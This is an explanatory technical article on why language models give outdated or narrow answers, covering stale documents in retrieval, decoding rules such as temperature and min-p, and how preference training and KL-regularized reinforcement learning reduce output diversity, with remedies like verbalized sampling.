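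A model given the right documentation may still not use it correctly. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, mostly small and older, on 270 library changes made after December 2023. When the models were given only a short description of the change, about 75% of their programs adopted it, and 43% of those programs ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%, and asking the models to reason and check their work raised it by about another 11 percentage points. When programs failed to adopt a change, they most often left the function out (42% of failures). Only 16% of these failures came from using the old function.

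A related problem affects assistants that remember what users tell them. *STALE* (2026) covers 400 scenarios in which new information implies that a remembered fact no longer holds. Models that recognized that a memory was outdated did not always use the newer fact, and they often went along with questions that assumed the old one.

Search can even lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly without any documents. They then added one document, based on an official source, that supported the former answer.

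On medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 30% of its correct answers after being shown an outdated document, and Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. These higher figures partly measure how well the models follow instructions. In a separate test, GPT-5.5, a stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing an outdated document.

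The models tended to follow the document they received, whether it was old or new. When they received an up-to-date document instead of an old one, they corrected 97–100% of their wrong medical answers, so these errors do not show a preference for old information.

Giving the date of the question did little to help. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the question's date, so that the document was valid on the earlier date and out of date on the later one. Models followed the document only 4–14 percentage points less often on the later date. When the prompt also said when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A publication date alone does not show whether guidance still applies, because a guideline from 2015 may still be current.

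Ranking the documents by relevance and date reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. The researchers supplied the documents themselves, so these figures do not measure how often assistants with live web search make such mistakes.

### Which questions bring out old answers

How long ago an answer changed seems to matter a great deal. Ahmed and colleagues also asked twelve models about medical recommendations without giving them any documents. The models got 88–100% right when the recommendation had changed years before their training, but only 61–90% when it had changed close to their training or later. The recent questions may have been harder, and some of the errors probably occurred because the models hadn't seen the change. But the gap more likely arose because people have had time to write about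 the recommendations adopted years ago. If models favored old answers just because they are old, they should also do poorly on the earlier changes, since plenty of text recommending the abandoned treatments still exists.

Models are therefore probably most likely to give an old answer when a question doesn't specify a date and the answer changed shortly before the training cutoff, especially if few people wrote about the change. A club's new coach and a renamed library function are typical examples. This tendency is weak or absent when the change is long settled or when the prompt already points to the newer answer, as code written around a new function does. Models also choose old library versions that still work, but those versions are also popular, and the evidence does not show whether age or popularity explains the choice.

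## The most likely output and how sampling favours it

If a model gives a club's former coach a probability of 60%, how often it names that coach depends on the sampling rule. Some rules follow the model's probabilities unchanged, so it names the coach in about 60% of its answers. Others favour the mode, the single most probable output, so it names the coach more often.

### Mode, average and typical sample

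Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips, called the mode, is all heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, because each tail in place of a head makes a sequence 1.5 times less probable. But only one sequence has 100 heads, while about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60. About 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads. These runs are typical samples, and the mode is so improbable that in practice it never appears.

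If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the average flip is 0.6, which no flip can produce. Text has no average in this sense, so a claim that a model writes "average" prose has to mean that its output is close to the most probable text or to a typical sample. These can look very different. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but someone who had read thousands of records of real flips would find it bizarre. Likewise, choosing the most probable text can produce something unlike nearly everything in the model's training text.

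Pretraining alone does not make a model concentrate on the most likely output, because log loss heavily penalizes giving almost no probability to text that occurs. In the example of 900 texts with one answer and 100 with another, it would penalize a model that almost ruled out the second answer. Similarly, a model trained on records of the coin would learn to give heads a probability of about 60%, so sequences sampled from it would have about the same share of heads as the training data.

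Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found much the same in translation. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and sampled translations according to the models' probabilities. The samples were reasonably close to human translations in their lengths, words and word pairs. Beam search, which keeps and extends several of the most probable partial texts at each step, produced translations that differed more from the human ones and were usually shorter.

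### How temperature changes the odds

Temperature, written T, changes every probability before the software draws a token:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + p₃^(1/T) + …)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a question has four possible answers, A to D, with probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5%. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the formula squares each probability, giving 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025. Dividing these by their sum, 0.365, gives about 68, 25, 6 and 1%. The table compares these results with those at other temperatures.

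| Setting | A | B | C | D | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0.37 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 68% | 25% | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Temperature 2 | 38% | 29% | 21% | 12% | 0.29 |
| Greedy choice | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Min-p of 0.1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0.37 |

A low temperature therefore amplifies the most common answer and narrows the range of outputs. It can also increase the lead of older facts that are already more likely. In the earlier example of a company with a new chief executive, a model that matched its training text would name the successor 9% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, that falls to 1%. If the successor's name were the more common one in the training text, the same setting would amplify that name instead, because temperature acts on an answer's probability regardless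 of its age.

In long texts, the effect builds up over many tokens. A temperature of 0.5 raises the coin's probability of heads from 60% to 69%, so a typical run of 100 flips has about 69 heads. Only about 4% of runs with the original coin have at least that many.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, and sampling does the same as the temperature approaches zero. This does not always produce the most probable complete text. Suppose an answer starts with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. If ten equally likely endings can follow "yes", each of those complete answers has a probability of 6%. If one ending follows "no" 90% of the time, that complete answer has a probability of 36%, but greedy decoding misses it because it starts with "yes".

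### What truncation removes

Truncation rules set the probability of some tokens to zero and scale up the rest. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p, also called nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, the rule keeps answers A, B and C, which add up to 95%, and removes only D, because A and B alone add up to 80%.

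Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Turning Up the Heat*, sets the cutoff at a fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff in the example is 5%, which D just meets. Raising the fraction to 0.2 would raise the cutoff to 10% and exclude D.

Top-p and min-p differ most at high temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a model completing the sentence that a rainbow results from the refraction and dispersion of "light". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, but a temperature of 3 lowers it to 34.4%. Top-p raises it only to 38.2%, because it keeps many poor words that together hold a lot of probability. Min-p raises it to 80.9% and leaves "sunlight" as the only alternative. After "The battle that ensued", where many continuations make sense, min-p keeps at least six.

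Removing the tail can improve a text because the small risk of choosing a bad word at each step adds up. If 5% of the probability at each step is on words that do not fit, a text of 100 tokens has only a 0.6% chance of avoiding them all. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proved that removing tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero chance of occurring in the language. Pretrained models tend to spread their probability too widely, so truncation partly corrects an error as well as narrowing the output.

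But these rules use only probabilities, so they can't separate rare correct words from wrong ones. If the name of a real but obscure café has a probability of 1%, they may exclude it along with the wrong words.

### Very likely text that is poor

Around 2019, several results showed that searching for the most probable text, which many researchers had treated as the obvious way to use a model, could produce very poor output. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue 5,000 passages from web pages. With greedy choice, 74% of the continuations ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With beam search, 29% did. The rate was 0.28% for human text and 0.22% for sampling without truncation.

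The looping text was far more predictable than human writing. The model's perplexity was 1.5 on its own greedy text and 12.4 on the human text. Text sampled without truncation was less predictable than human writing, with a perplexity of 22.7, and was often incoherent. Top-p sampling at 0.95 came closest to the human figure, at 13.1.

Each time a model repeats a phrase, another repetition becomes more probable, so loops sustain themselves. Holtzman and colleagues also suggest that human text seldom stays highly predictable for long because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, the most probable text would be poor even if a model estimated the probability of each next word very accurately.

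A model's most probable output can be a bad one even in translation, where the original sentence limits what a good output can be. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search that is certain to find a translation model's most probable output. Adding a word cannot raise a text's total probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far. When they used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them. With a larger model, it was empty for 25.8%.

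An empty output can be more probable than any full translation because the model spreads probability over many possible translations. If a model gives each word of a 20-word translation a probability of 70%, the whole translation has a probability of only 0.08%, so an empty output with a probability of 0.1% is more likely. Beam search, which kept ten partial texts at a time, never returned an empty translation in this test, but only because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of sentences.

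Much of the problem with highly probable translations came from comparing texts of different lengths. For sentences where the slower search was practical, Stahlberg and Byrne restricted it to translations of the same length as the human one. The most probable translation of that length scored slightly better than the one from beam search.

Eikema and Aziz argue that the mode, the most probable output, is a poor summary of what a model has learned. They sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence. On text similar to the training data, 7–29% of sentences, depending on the language pair, received at least one empty translation. Those sentences received an average of only 1.2 empty translations each. So even if an empty translation was the mode, its probability was only roughly 0.1%. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that criticism should consider the whole distribution, but puts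 more emphasis on finding out what causes bad modes.

A single random sample scored lower on average than a translation found by beam search. When Eikema and Aziz drew 30 translations and chose the one most similar to the others, it scored on average about as well as beam search or slightly better. This method uses the whole set of samples instead of the mode, but it still gives the user one central answer and discards the unusual ones. Narrowing can be useful when someone needs one reliable translation, though it is a drawback when they want 30 different stories.

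### Whether looser sampling restores variety

Raising the temperature should fix the narrowness of model outputs if sampling causes most of it, but it often increases errors too. Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on school math problems. Without truncation, accuracy fell from 30% at a temperature of 0.7 to 18% at 1 and zero at 1.5. With min-p, it fell from 35% to 31% and then 18% at the same temperatures, and reached zero at 3. Researchers dispute the benefits of min-p, as in the critical analysis *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), but accuracy fell under every rule in the test as the temperature rose.

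Math problems have one right answer, so they can show the errors but not the variety gained. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, measured both. They define validity as the probability that an output is acceptable, and diversity as

diversity = e^H / number of acceptable outputs

H is the entropy of the acceptable outputs, the sum of −p ln p, where p is each output's probability after scaling so that they add up to 1. A model that named all 50 US states equally often would score 1, and one that always named the same state would score 0.02. The four answers in the earlier example score 0.78 at temperature 1 and 0.56 at temperature 0.5.

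For short tasks such as naming a random state or listing random digits, Banayeeanzade and colleagues could calculate the probability of every acceptable output. When they asked a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for three random digits, it gave a few sequences probabilities orders of magnitude higher than the rest. Raising the temperature brought the acceptable sequences closer to equal probability, but it also moved more probability to invalid text. When the task was naming a state, invalid text also took a substantial share of the probability before the states were close to equally likely.

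Truncation should in principle keep out invalid text, but it could not do so cleanly for stories because good and bad tokens were mixed together far down the ranking. In one example, a Qwen3.5 model had to continue a story that began with "In". The 208th-ranked token produced "Ineeded to write a story", while the 42,273rd, "cartoons", led to a story that the judge, another language model, gave full marks. A cutoff that included "cartoons" would also let in thousands of worse tokens.

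The researchers then measured the most variety each rule could produce in stories and other open-ended texts while keeping at least 80% of them acceptable. They scored variety by how much the texts differed in meaning. Temperature alone and top-p both scored 0.25, min-p 0.29 and top-k 0.33. A filter based on which tokens could lead to acceptable text, applied to only the first two tokens, scored 0.40. The spreads around these averages overlap, so the order of the rules is uncertain. But the filter's result suggests that the models could produce more variety than they do with ordinary sampling.

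Losses at each step also multiply. If a rule keeps 90% of the acceptable continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12% of the acceptable texts remain possible. Larger models ranked tokens slightly better overall, but when 80% of the tokens kept by the cutoff had to be valid, only a small share of the acceptable continuations remained, and that share did not rise steadily with model size.

The result was different for naming states. Banayeeanzade and colleagues set Llama 3.1 8B's cutoff to the number of valid tokens at each step, without specifying which tokens were valid. With the right temperature, this produced perfect validity and diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, and the ordinary rules had failed only because they put the cutoff in the wrong place. Looser sampling can therefore restore variety when the possible answers are few and well known, but it works less well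 for stories, where nobody can list the acceptable continuations in advance.

These results have two limitations. For open-ended tasks, the judge agreed with people about which answers were acceptable only 81% of the time in a sample of 100 texts. The diversity measure also treats all acceptable answers as equally desirable. That makes sense for random digits, but a model that named each country exactly as often as its training text does would score poorly, even though it had not reduced the variety found in that text.

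### Narrowness at the default settings

Users of many recent models cannot make the sampling more random. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from its default. Vincent Schmalbach's blog reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore these settings. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists similar restrictions for most of the company's reasoning models up to the GPT-5 series.

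Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the default temperature of 1 and warns that lower values may cause looping. Such looping resembles what Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2, although Google's explanation is that it optimized Gemini 3's reasoning for the default setting.

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so temperature cannot cause any narrowness that appears at that setting. Olmo 3's probabilities for random digits were already very uneven before any change in temperature. This fits Thennal D K and Hatzel's earlier finding that changing the temperature made no meaningful difference to how alike models' stories were. Low temperatures and truncation can make outputs narrower, but much of the narrowness evidently comes from the probabilities themselves.

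Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open which stage of training produces these probabilities. Base models tend to spread probability too widely, which suggests that later stages, such as preference training, are responsible. But the prompt also matters. Fortier and colleagues made a base model's metaphors converge on a river just by starting its reply the way a chatbot would.

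## How preference training favours familiar answers

In preference training, people or other models compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to give answers scores that predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. When the raters are people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters prefer familiar text, the reward model learns to score it higher, and the language model's outputs shift toward answers that were already common.

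Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Verbalized Sampling*, starting from psychology. People tend to like things more after seeing them often, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. Raters may therefore favor typical text even when an unusual answer is just as good, a tendency called typicality bias.

### From raters' tastes to probabilities

To measure how typical an answer is, Zhang and colleagues use the probability that a base model gives it, because a base model has learned to predict an enormous amount of ordinary text. They assume that the reward for an answer y to a prompt x has three parts:

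r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and π_ref(y | x) is the base model's probability for the whole answer ("ref" stands for reference). The weight α is zero if raters ignore typicality and positive if they favor it. The last term, ε, is noise that depends only on the prompt. The logarithm is natural, so if α is 0.5, an answer ten times as probable as an equally good alternative gets about 1.15 more reward.

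The next premise concerns what the training maximizes. A model trained for reward alone would do best by giving only the highest-scoring answer, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explained. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

objective = average r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, π is the distribution of answers from the model being trained, and β is the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over answers drawn from π, which is zero when the two distributions are the same.

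For a single prompt, the objective is the sum over all possible answers of

π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the best distribution, no small shift of probability from one answer to another can increase the total. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the best distribution, π*:

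π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training for this objective thus multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With the biased reward in the formula, the term α log π_ref becomes an extra power of π_ref. The noise cancels because it is the same for every answer to the prompt:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(x, y)/β)

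The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, which has the same effect on those answers as a temperature below 1.

If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, for example, the power is 5. Applying it to the earlier four answers changes their probabilities from 50, 30, 15 and 5% to about 93, 7, 0.2 and under 0.01%. The rarest answer goes from one output in 20 to roughly one in 100,000, and the collision probability rises from 0.37 to 0.86. The change is in the model's parameters, so it remains when a user samples at a temperature of 1.

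Preference training would amplify answers that were already likely under the base model. It would favour an old answer over a newer one only if the base model gave the old answer a higher probability.

### Evidence that raters favor typical text

Zhang and colleagues tested the first premise on HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful in 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with the base version of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

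By the Llama measure, an answer had about a 59% chance of winning when it was one standard deviation more typical than its rival, and about a 41% chance when it was one standard deviation less typical. This preference is moderate, and raters still chose the less typical answer in many cases.

These values of α can't be used directly in the power 1 + α/β, because the researchers fitted α to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Using 0.57 with β at 0.1 would give a power of 6.7. But if every answer were 200 tokens long, the equivalent weight on the whole answer would be about 0.003, and the power would be only 1.03. At that length, a much weaker penalty, such as β at 0.001, would give a power of nearly 4. The test supports a positive α, but it doesn't show how strongly preference training narrows any particular model.

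The test also cannot fully separate typicality from quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear prose may be both more probable and more helpful. Part of the measured α could therefore reflect a reasonable preference for better answers.

Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in four more preference datasets, where raters preferred the more probable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. But those comparisons did not control for correctness, and in one of the datasets the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than a person.

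### Narrowing without biased raters

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective can concentrate outputs even if raters have no bias. Their argument depends on what the KL penalty does, and the penalty comes in two versions:

reverse KL = average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y), over answers from π

forward KL = average of log π_ref(y) − log π(y), over answers from π_ref

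Reverse KL, used in the derivation above, is large when the trained model often gives answers that the base model almost never gives. It increases only slightly when the trained model drops one of the base model's answers. Forward KL is large when the trained model stops giving answers that the base model gives. Researchers therefore often call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering", which suggests that switching to forward KL would preserve variety.

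According to GX-Chen and colleagues, this intuition comes from fitting simple shapes, such as a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks under either version. What matters more is the distribution that the objective rewards most. For reverse KL, that is the π* derived above, and comparing two answers under it removes the constant Z:

log(π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β

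R is the reward, whatever it consists of. If two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero for any β, so their ratio is the same as in the base model. An answer that was 15 times rarer than another remains 15 times rarer. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a lack of diversity, because they call a distribution diverse only if all high-reward answers are likely. But training hasn't amplified the more common answer, since the two answers keep their relative shares.

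Unequal rewards can have a large effect. Suppose A, B and C in the four-answer example have equal rewards, and D, which the base model gives 5% of the time, has a reward 0.1 higher.

| Penalty strength β | D's share after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5% |
| 0.05 | 28% |
| 0.02 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% |

At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by more than 10⁴³. A tiny accidental difference in reward can therefore determine which answer the model gives.

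The two accounts are compatible. Typicality bias is one reason equally good answers receive different rewards, and a weak penalty magnifies the difference. But biased ratings should make outputs gather around what the base model already favored, while unbiased but slightly uneven scores should make them gather around whatever scored highest, which may be an unusual answer.

Real training can also narrow outputs more than the equation predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Equal rewards should have preserved the base model's proportions. Yet in every ordinary run except one, the model ended up giving the same number each time, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

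*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains how training can reduce variety when answers are graded only as right or wrong. As the penalty for departing from the base model weakens, the ideal distribution approaches that of the base model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. A real model usually cannot represent that distribution exactly, so training produces an approximation, and a weak penalty makes accuracy count for more than variety in determining which one.

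In Dymetman's example, the base model gives three correct answers 10%, 22% and 18% of the time and is otherwise wrong. One candidate model is correct 93% of the time and keeps those proportions among its correct answers. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the third answer in 88% of all cases, although the base model gave the second answer more often. The objective is higher for this narrower model once β falls below about 0.06.

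Without a KL penalty, a model that always gives one correct answer scores as well as a model that varies among all the correct ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to reward maximization itself, with the KL penalty only counteracting it. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues presented the same penalty as the reason trained models could keep the base model's fluency and diversity. That effect depends on the penalty being strong enough and the rewards being close to equal.

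### When checking favors an unusual answer

Familiarity should matter most when several answers are equally good. Many jokes about coffee are equally acceptable, so a slight preference for typical wording can decide which one a model tells. A math problem is different if a program can check the result. If the correct answer has a base probability of 0.1% and earns a reward of 1, while every other answer earns zero, ideal training with β at 0.1 would raise the correct answer's probability to about 96%.

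This works only if the model produces the correct answer during training, since a program cannot reward an answer that never comes up. Checking can also give two correct methods of solving a problem the same reward. The model then keeps favouring the more familiar method or, as in the experiment with 1 and 2, may come to use only that one.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much checkable rewards narrow outputs. They had different versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model answer every prompt 16 times each. Their main measure of diversity was how far apart the answers were in meaning.

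Six versions went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, mostly with rewards for math, code or following instructions. On average, they kept 93% of the base model's diversity. The versions trained on code kept 88%, while the one trained to follow instructions kept 99%. But this training also had little effect on accuracy. The six versions solved 50–61% of school math problems, compared with 56% for the base model, so the results do not show that a model can become highly accurate without losing diversity.

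Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards narrowed another version's answers much more. This was the final stage of training, after training on example answers and preferences, and it reduced diversity on the school math problems by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

Some variety is lost because models give fewer wrong answers. To separate this from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again with the wrong answers removed. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained. The figure was 57–64% for math, 38% for one coding test and under 10% for another. Judging the harm by the overall diversity score would therefore overestimate it far more in some tasks than in others.

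### Base models and their trained versions

Kirk and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison that later researchers often cite. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), the comparison found that RLHF reduced the variety of summaries, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference for instruction following. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the baseline as models already trained on example answers, not base models. The comparison therefore measures the added effect of RLHF but not any variety lost earlier.

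*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares a base model, Llama 3.1, with four trained versions of it. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, Meta's own trained version answered 7 most of the time. The base model's answers were much more evenly spread, but 7 was its most common answer too. Training made an existing favourite far more common, as the power formula predicts.

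The trained versions also tended to avoid repeats when generating random numbers. In lists of ten random numbers from 0 to 10, the most common number of repeats was three for both a real random generator and the base model, but zero for every trained version.

This predictability made the models easier to beat in games. West and Potts had them play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read the probabilities of their next move. The 70-billion-parameter base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate, and the gap was 50 points for Meta's trained version.

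A small test with poems offers some evidence that raters dislike unusual text. People compared poems by the base model and two trained versions on four topics. The base model's poems won for originality on all four topics but for overall preference on only one. Preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. These correlations are rough because each model had only five poems per topic, and raters may have disliked some original poems because they were bad.

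A trained model may be able to describe a distribution that it fails to produce. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked for the distribution in a single call, it gave the right proportions.

Across five such tasks, Jang and colleagues measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the target probabilities and the actual ones. The average error was 0.03 when the model described the distribution and 0.52 when it gave separate answers. They tried seven changes to the prompt, including step-by-step reasoning, and the best lowered the error for separate answers only to 0.43. On opinion survey questions, having the model describe the distribution of people's answers also gave less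 than half the error of having it play many individual respondents. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the researchers found similar favorite numbers in five other model families.

The average error rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.34 in the trained version for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. According to public descriptions, the Mistral model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, and without RLHF. The narrowing therefore cannot come only from raters' preferences.

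Jang and colleagues found that the error in OLMo 2 grew at every stage of training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after direct preference optimization (DPO) and 0.44 after training with checkable rewards. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

Karouzos and colleagues found a different pattern in two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same three stages with different data. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

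| Stage | Think version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left | 38 | 34 |

The Think version's example answers came from only two other models, which probably explains the steep early drop in variety. The Instruct version began as a copy of the fine-tuned Think model, and further training on examples from more sources restored some of the variety. DPO then removed much of what remained. The stage at which variety fell depended on the data as well as the method, but both versions ended with about the same amount.

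These results limit how much typicality bias can explain. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that the diversity of poems from Tulu, a trained version of Llama, fell from 45% in the base model to 21% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after DPO, a form of preference training. The larger drop came before any training on preference data. DPO still cut the remaining diversity roughly in half, so preference training appears to be one cause of the lost diversity, but not the only one.

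Larger models also lose variety in post-training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared how varied the characters, places and other features were in stories by Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Variety increased with size among base models but decreased with size among post-trained models. Models that fitted the fine-tuning examples more closely also gave less varied answers. A plausible explanation is that larger models copy the narrow range of those examples more accurately.

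Less variety often came with better answers, though. In story writing, a judge model rated both fully trained versions of Olmo 3 above the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, even though their output was about 63% less diverse.

### Models that are too varied

If models copy the narrowness of their training examples, they should also be able to copy variety. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by comparing collision probability, the chance that two outputs match exactly, between a model and the people it was supposed to match. They divided the model's probability by the people's. A ratio of 1 means equal variety, a higher ratio means the model is too narrow, and a lower ratio means it is too varied. For long outputs, they used average similarity instead of exact matches.

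They started with four small instruction-tuned models. On questions from three large surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were too uniform. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote programs that were less alike in structure than people's accepted solutions.

Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model. Supervised fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the survey ratios close to 1 for all four models, and it moved the programming ratios toward 1 whether they started above or below it. In a separate test using artificial languages with exactly known probabilities, small models trained on limited data could also end up too narrow or too varied.

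Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on how wrong the variety can be:

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

C is the collision probability, and the divergence is the forward kind. If the divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. Collision probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the limit rules out nothing once the divergence reaches 1. This makes it less useful for long answers, since a divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens.

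The result also applies to models that learn to match a set of human answers. Preference training has a different target, so more preference data won't necessarily restore human variety. If the raters share a bias, more ratings would only teach the reward model that bias more accurately.

### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is verbalized sampling, which changes only the prompt. A user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. Zhang and colleagues reason that even a model that always gives its most likely reply will produce varied answers this way, because the most likely reply to such a request is a varied list. The method increased diversity in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times compared with asking for one answer at a time.

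People also noticed the difference when they rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. The method takes more computing than asking for a single answer, and smaller models sometimes wrote worse text with it. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

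Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when someone uses a model cannot by themselves undo the narrowing. They base this on switching off the Think version's step-by-step reasoning, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks and did not restore variety. They did not test asking for several answers, as verbalized sampling does. In the Tulu model after DPO, verbalized sampling kept about 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for ordinary requests, so much of the variety was still available.

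Verbalized sampling still favours answers that are frequent in the training text. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in the ordinary way, it kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When they used verbalized sampling, the probabilities it stated were close to the states' shares in RedPajama, an open collection of training text, so less-mentioned states still came up less often.

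A method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA, goes further and tries to make all good answers equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues set a minimum reward for a good answer and choose the good answer z that the base model finds most probable. Every good answer y then gets a new reward:

new R(y) = R(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Rarer answers get a larger bonus. In the log-ratio equation, this bonus exactly cancels the difference in base probability, so ideal training would give each of the four answers in the earlier example a probability of 25%.

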